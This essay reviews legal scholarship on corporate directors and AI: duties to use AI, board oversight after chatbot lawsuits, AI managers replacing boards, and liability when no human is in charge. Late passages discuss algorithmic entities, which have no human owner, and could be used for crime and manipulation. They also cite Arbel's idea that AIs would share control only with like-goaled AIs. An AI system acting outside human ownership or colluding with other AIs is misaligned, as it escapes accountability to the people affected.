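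### When would a director have to use AI?

The argument for a duty to use AI starts from the duty to be informed. If directors must consider the material information reasonably available to them, and AI makes far more of it available, they may eventually have to use AI. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, call this expected development the "AI judgment rule". They think directors should typically compare their strategies with an AI's prediction, and that courts might one day expect them to use AI to correct their biases. Directors who did neither could lose the protection of the business judgment rule. Petrin is more cautious and would wait until AI use is common and its benefits are proven. He cites a suggestion that this may happen first in risk management and compliance, where companies already use AI widely.

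It is unclear whether boards commonly use AI yet. Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) reports a Nasdaq survey from May in which only 10% of respondents said they used AI in board work and 40% had no plans to. But the survey also mentions estimates that about two-thirds of board members use AI in their role, although only 8% of the directors and executives surveyed said their board had an approved tool. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), reports that 86% of Canadian directors said AI was not yet part of regular strategy discussions. A court would be unlikely to blame a director for not using AI privately, since Lee had just told boards to stop tolerating such use.

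The evidence of better results is also thin for the decisions that boards make. Helleringer and Möslein point to Coca-Cola, which reported a 189% increase in sales from marketing based on data and AI. A company's own account of its advertising is weak evidence that AI helps a board choose a takeover. They also acknowledge that information costs money, and that directors may weigh that cost against its value. Prediction works badly where the past is a poor guide, as in an unprecedented geopolitical crisis, and even in hiring executives about 70% of the variation in performance remains unexplained. Some experiments also find that people tend to follow AI advice completely rather than combine it with their own reasoning. A duty to consult AI could therefore increase the over-reliance that Petrin warns about.

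Bell thinks it would be too prescriptive to make boards consult the whole "universe" of digital information, and that they should instead ask whether they have enough reliable information to decide. But he suggests that directors facing large volumes of data consider whether they should check their view with a suitable AI program. His position seems about right for now. In the takeover example, a board would have trouble explaining why it refused to let software search 200,000 contracts for hidden debts when every competitor did so cheaply, but not why it declined to ask a chatbot whether the merger was a good idea.

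### What boards can learn from outsiders' lawsuits

Courts have decided much more about companies' liability for AI than about directors' duties concerning it. Petrin therefore works from the "outside in", using injured outsiders' claims to identify what managers must guard against. Air Canada's loss over its chatbot shows that a company is liable for false information its software gives customers. The suit over the death of Megan Garcia's son shows that chatbot makers must consider users' mental health before releasing a product. Petrin draws practical duties from such cases, including testing reliability, adding safeguards and warnings, and monitoring systems for bias, privacy violations and physical harm.

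Lawsuits can also be warning signs under the oversight duty. In 2026 a US jury found Meta and YouTube liable, holding that they had deliberately designed addictive platforms that caused a plaintiff's body dysmorphia and self-harm. The Harvard law professor John Coates asked what the boards of Meta and Alphabet, YouTube's parent, would "do with this fact". Petrin notes that Delaware directors can't ignore red flags that are "visible to the careful observer". He concludes that managers would find it hard to defend doing nothing once a harm had led to a successful lawsuit.

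But a jury can find a company negligent without finding the bad faith that an oversight claim against its directors requires. The law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that AI does not turn the oversight duty into a negligence rule. Passador and Montagnani blur this distinction when they cite *Marchand* to say that a failure to monitor may be a breach "even absent bad faith".

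The verdict helps a shareholder prove that the directors knew of the danger, but the shareholder must still show that they consciously did nothing. Suppose Meta's board read the verdict, took advice, appealed, and kept the disputed features with a new warning. Another jury might find Meta negligent again, but the directors would not have ignored the problem. They would be in serious trouble only if they had never discussed it or knew their response was a sham. Delaware courts are also more willing to hear claims about lawbreaking than about business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over subprime mortgage losses, which it regarded as a business risk. Directors could try to describe the occasional damages award as a business risk too, but this would be harder if the product harmed children's health and was the company's main business.

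Petrin's method also offers little help with harms that nobody has yet suffered, though it works well for misleading chatbots and addictive feeds, which have already led to lawsuits. Petrin acknowledges that when a harm is unforeseeable, it is hard to show a breach by managers as well as by companies. Matera's partial answer is to watch for signs that the monitoring itself has failed. If a bank's fraud-detection system raises fewer alerts each month while regulators and whistleblowers report more fraud, the directors have reason to question the system even if it has given no warning of a problem. A board that kept relying on it might be acting in bad faith.

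A company's wrong can more easily lead to a finding against its managers in Australia, where carelessness is enough for a breach and a public regulator, ASIC, can sue. Courts there judge a director's care in light of the company's circumstances, which include "any breach or potential breach of law by the corporation", in the words of a 2020 decision that Bell cites. If an Australian company lost a case like the one against Meta and YouTube and its directors carelessly failed to respond, ASIC could seek penalties and disqualification without proving bad faith.

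## Who would be liable if AI replaced the directors?

Petrin argued in 2019 that AI would eventually be able to run companies without human managers. He divides managers' work into administrative work, such as scheduling, allocating resources and reporting, and judgment work, which calls for creative, analytical, strategic and interpersonal skills. Hardly anyone disputes that machines will take over the administrative work. Sceptics think AI will only assist with judgment work, while believers think it will match or exceed people at it. Petrin leans towards the believers. He finds it easier to imagine machines beating humans at everything than to accept that humans will always be better at something.

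Petrin uses two surveys by consulting firms to find out how much of the job is administrative. In one, Accenture asked managers below board level, in 14 countries and 17 industries, how they spent their time. They spent 53% on administrative coordination and control, 30% on solving problems and collaborating, 10% on strategy and innovation, and 7% on relationships. He concludes that AI can already do, or will soon be able to do, more than half of managers' work.

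Directors in McKinsey's survey, by contrast, spent 27% of their time on strategy, 20% on performance management, 13% on organisation, culture and talent, 12% on investments and mergers, 10% on governance and compliance, 9% on risk management and 9% on relations with shareholders and others. In a footnote, Petrin counts all the time spent on strategy, organisation and relations as judgment work, which makes 49%. He assumes that at least half of the remaining 51% is judgment work too, which adds 25.5%. The total is 74.5%, although he gives it as about 72%. His assumption matters more than this arithmetic error, because the total would be about 62% if only a quarter of the remaining work needed judgment. Hours also don't measure a task's importance, since a board may need only one afternoon to choose a chief executive.

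The evidence that AI could do the judgment work was thin when Petrin reviewed it in 2023. Two strategy experts asked ChatGPT for disruptive ideas for a large European transport company, and its suggestions closely resembled those from a workshop of executives. In another study, GPT-4 scored in the top 1% for originality on a standard creativity test. Both studies tested whether AI could produce ideas, but a board also has to choose one and commit money to it. AI has also improved a great deal since then, so these results are a poor guide to what it can do now.

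In 2019 Petrin cited experts who thought highly advanced machine intelligence could arrive in 20 to 30 years, or about 2039 to 2049. Some leading figures now expect it much sooner. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of a minimal version before 2028 at over 50%, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Both work for a company that sells AI, but even if their forecasts are several years too early, Petrin's scenario is much closer than it looked when he wrote.

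### Has any company done it?

The law is a more immediate obstacle, because most jurisdictions require directors to be human. Bana and Julka (2026) point out in *The rise of AI board members* that the UK requires at least one director to be an individual. Reports of AI directors therefore need checking. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had given a program called VITAL a seat and a vote on its board, but Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) write in *Self-Driving Corporations?* that VITAL was legally only an observer. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company announced a more limited role for "Aiden Insight", which Fortune (2024) describes as a non-voting observer that would assess risks and monitor compliance.

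Kazakhstan went further in 2025 by appointing an AI as an independent, voting member of the board of its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, according to Bana and Julka. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that the startup Skyfall AI wants to buy a business and appoint an AI as its chief executive, tasked with doubling revenue. Most boards are far more cautious. According to Birchall's *Bots in the boardroom* (2026), they use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy.

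### Why the board might disappear

Petrin expects boards to shrink as AI takes over their tasks, and eventually to merge with management. His main reason is agency costs, which are the losses owners suffer when the people running their company serve themselves, plus the cost of monitoring those people. These costs can be large. Wells Fargo, for example, admitted opening about 3.5 million accounts without its customers' knowledge, which inflated its earnings and share price. The scandal had cost the bank more than $4.5 billion by the time Enriques and Zetzsche described it in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020).

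A company has a board above its executives largely to keep these costs down. Petrin argues that AI can be free of the conflicts of interest that often affect human managers, which would leave a supervising board with little to do. Boards also have several members because the work is too much for one person and a group brings different views. An AI system does not run short of time, and Petrin thinks programmers could reproduce the benefits of a diverse group's decisions in it. The result would be fused management under a single system. Shareholders might still choose the system, and could replace it with one that took more or fewer risks.

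Enriques and Zetzsche call this kind of prediction the "tech nirvana fallacy", because it compares a perfect machine with imperfect people. Somebody still has to select the software and control its data, and suppliers will design their products to please that person. If a chief executive chooses the system that recommends executive pay, shareholders should expect it to recommend generous pay. Directors who have learned to question a chief executive's figures may be slower to question a machine's, so AI could increase agency costs.

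Their argument about conflicts of interest doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Some of their other arguments look weaker now than they did in 2020, when they doubted that software could handle fuzzy ethical norms or questions without a yes-or-no answer. Chatbots now discuss both at length.

It does need adapting to Petrin's scenario, in which no manager is left to choose the software. His later work suggests that the AI's supplier would take the manager's place. Petrin pointed out in 2024 that companies commonly subscribe to AI from outside suppliers, who control the algorithms. Authority over the system then lies partly, and in some respects wholly, outside the company. The supplier may also use what its system learns from one customer's data to serve others, and many customers lack the bargaining power to prevent this. In *AI As a Service*, Petrin describes the result as a loss of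 authority and control for the businesses using AI, and a new dependence on its suppliers.

Shareholders who replace a self-interested chief executive with an AI system could instead be exposed to the self-interest of its supplier, which ordinarily owes them no fiduciary duty. The supplier's system might manage two rival airlines, for example, or keep choosing the supplier's own cloud service over a cheaper one. Petrin wrote in 2019 that AI could solve agency costs between shareholders and management. His 2024 work suggests that it could instead shift the conflict to one between shareholders and the supplier, over which corporate law has less control.

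### The AI manager buys a worthless mine

Suppose a listed mining company has replaced all its human directors and executives with an AI manager rented from a software supplier. The AI spends $300 million on a worthless lithium deposit after reading a geological survey of the wrong site. Human directors who made this mistake might face a derivative claim for failing to inform themselves, although they would probably not end up paying. Petrin describes three ways the law could respond when there are no human directors to sue.

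Legislators could abolish managers' liability. Shareholders would then bear the whole loss through the value of their shares, and the threat of a lawsuit would deter no one, though the supplier might lose customers. Petrin considers this plausible because successful actions against managers are already rare. After an honest mistake, abolition would make little difference to shareholders, since a typical Delaware charter clause already protects careless directors from damages. But suppose the deposit's seller had paid the supplier to make the system favour it. A human director who took such a payment would have breached the duty of loyalty, which these clauses don't excuse. Without managers' liability, the company would have to rely on its contract with the supplier and on the general law of fraud.

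Alternatively, the company could sue the AI manager itself. The AI would need legal personality, which Petrin now thinks is best avoided, or would have to operate through an ordinary company that sold management services. Either way, Petrin says, suing it would be pointless unless it had money. If the mining company had set aside $50 million for its AI manager, winning the case would only give the company its own money back. If the supplier had provided the $50 million, the company would recover a sixth of its loss, and the supplier would have a reason to be careful, at least up to that amount.

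The AI itself would be deterred only if losing money interfered with its goals. Arbel (2026) thinks this could happen in an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. The A-corp would own the resources its AIs needed, so the AIs would have a reason to avoid liability and to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. This prediction is theoretical and a poor basis for abandoning other remedies.

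In 2019 Petrin thought a system like product liability was "arguably more likely". The company and its shareholders would sue the software's developers and providers, and a court would decide whether the software was deficient or fell short of standards set in advance. This works well for the lithium deposit, because confusing two sites looks like a defect. The supplier would pay and could correct the fault for all its customers, though it would probably pass the cost on to them.

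The product model works less well if the system used the right survey and estimated a 60% chance of success, but the investment failed anyway. The failure wouldn't prove that the software was defective, any more than it would prove that human directors were careless. The court would have to decide which risks a good system would have taken, and courts use the business judgment rule to avoid that kind of question. If suppliers had to pay for every bad investment, they would sell very cautious software or refuse to sell to mining companies. They would also try to exclude liability in their contracts, and Armour and Eidenmüller object that courts would have to disregard those terms for Petrin's model to work. When Petrin returned to the three outcomes in 2024, he no longer described this one as the most likely.

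### Keeping humans as stewards

In May 2026, Petrin proposed a less drastic arrangement for managers who work alongside AI. Courts still insist on human judgment, but he expects AI to become capable enough that the wisdom of having a human decide "may well be questionable". Managers would then become stewards, who answer for the systems, processes and internal controls around the AI and much less for their personal part in each decision.

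At the mining company, a court would ask whether the stewards had tested the AI manager, whether it could spend $300 million without a second check, and whether anyone had investigated its earlier mistakes, not whether they should have bought the deposit. The stewards would have a good defence if they had required an independent geologist to confirm the site before any large purchase, even if the geologist had made the same mistake, but not if they had given the system control of all the company's money on its first day.

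This seems better than the three outcomes for a company with no managers, because somebody inside the company would have a reason to question the supplier. But Petrin doesn't say how badly a steward would have to fail before becoming liable. If courts applied Delaware's oversight duty, shareholders would have to prove bad faith, and stewards would hardly ever pay. If ordinary carelessness were enough, stewards could be worse off than today's directors. Stewards also can't test what the supplier refuses to show them, so they would need to negotiate access before signing the contract. Enriques and Zetzsche also want humans to supervise the technology, through board committees, but they expect the board to keep its core functions.

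### Who pays when the mine poisons a river?

Petrin's three outcomes concern the company's own losses. If the AI manager opened a mine that poisoned a river, people living downstream would sue the mining company. Under the entity liability that Petrin favours, they would not need to identify a person at fault.

Armour and Eidenmüller are mainly concerned with outsiders like these, which explains part of their disagreement with Petrin. They suggest making a company without human managers strictly liable for the harm its algorithm unlawfully causes. They think the company, which decides how to design and use its AI and benefits from it, can probably prevent such harm most cheaply, so they reject liability for software suppliers as inefficient. Their argument is convincing for a company that builds its own AI, but less so for one that rents a system it can't inspect. They accept that the manufacturer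 of a driverless car is best placed to prevent accidents, and a company that subscribes to an AI manager may have little more control over it than a passenger has over the car.

Strict liability also achieves little if the company has no money. Armour and Eidenmüller would therefore require it to carry liability insurance, and the authorities could refuse to register a company that had none. Insurers would charge safer companies less. The founders would also have to declare that the algorithm's goals fell within a permitted range, and a company that strayed outside it would have to close. The law could also make shareholders cover unpaid claims in proportion to their holdings. If the river claims came to $500 million and the mining company had only $100 million, an investor with 2% of the shares would owe $8 million. But investors can hide behind chains of foreign companies, a problem that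 compulsory insurance avoids.

Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, is more willing than Petrin to make an AI manager a legal person, once AI has self-awareness, agency and general intelligence. He thinks it would be a better fiduciary than a human, but he would not let it become a director or officer of a corporation. Corporations have so much influence on society that he wants people with experience of moral dilemmas in charge. He would let AI manage only private businesses in other legal forms, such as partnerships, and suggests size limits that include $10 billion in assets and 5,000 employees.

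Rhee recognises that an AI without assets would be a "dead end of liability". He would require insurance and a fund that businesses using AI managers pay into. These businesses would also have to register with the federal government, and a majority of the other managers or owners could always remove the AI. He doubts that insurance alone would be enough, because insurers have no experience pricing a risk that is both new and potentially very large. The same doubt applies to Armour and Eidenmüller's plan.

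Rhee's ban on AI in corporate management would also be fairly easy to get around, because he would let a corporation own a smaller business that an AI managed. The mining company could keep its human directors and put the dangerous mine into such a subsidiary. Armour and Eidenmüller expect "self-driving subsidiaries" to appear before fully self-driving companies, and warn that these subsidiaries would be an attractive way to avoid liability. The parent's shareholders might still sue its directors for setting one up, but the people downstream would depend mostly on the subsidiary's insurance and Rhee's fund.

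### Companies with nobody behind them

All these proposals assume that somebody owns the business. An algorithmic entity has no continuing human owner or manager. Software controls the legal entity and decides how to use the money it earns. Examples in the literature include entities that rent out cloud storage, run online gambling or offer services like Uber's. Petrin says that such entities can already be created, and that some may exist.

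If an algorithmic entity bought the worthless deposit, there would be no shareholders to compensate. If it poisoned the river, the people downstream could sue it, but they might not be able to find its assets. They would have no owner or steward to pursue, and perhaps no insurer. Their best hope might be to sue the software's developer, if they could identify one and prove the software was defective.

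Petrin accepts that algorithmic entities could support charities but thinks harm is more likely. An entity that is hard to find, deter or punish has an advantage in harassment, political manipulation, financial crime and terrorism. Law professor Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that their rise is inevitable, and called for swift and drastic regulation before they become a major threat to humanity. Armour and Eidenmüller regard such warnings as hyperbole, and Enriques and Zetzsche call the phenomenon "arguably fringe".

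Any one country would find it difficult to prevent such entities. Its government could refuse to register a company that had no insurance or no accountable human behind it, but the company could register somewhere less strict. Armour and Eidenmüller expect countries to compete for AI investment by offering lax rules, at least in the short run, and consider it naive to rely on voluntary cooperation.
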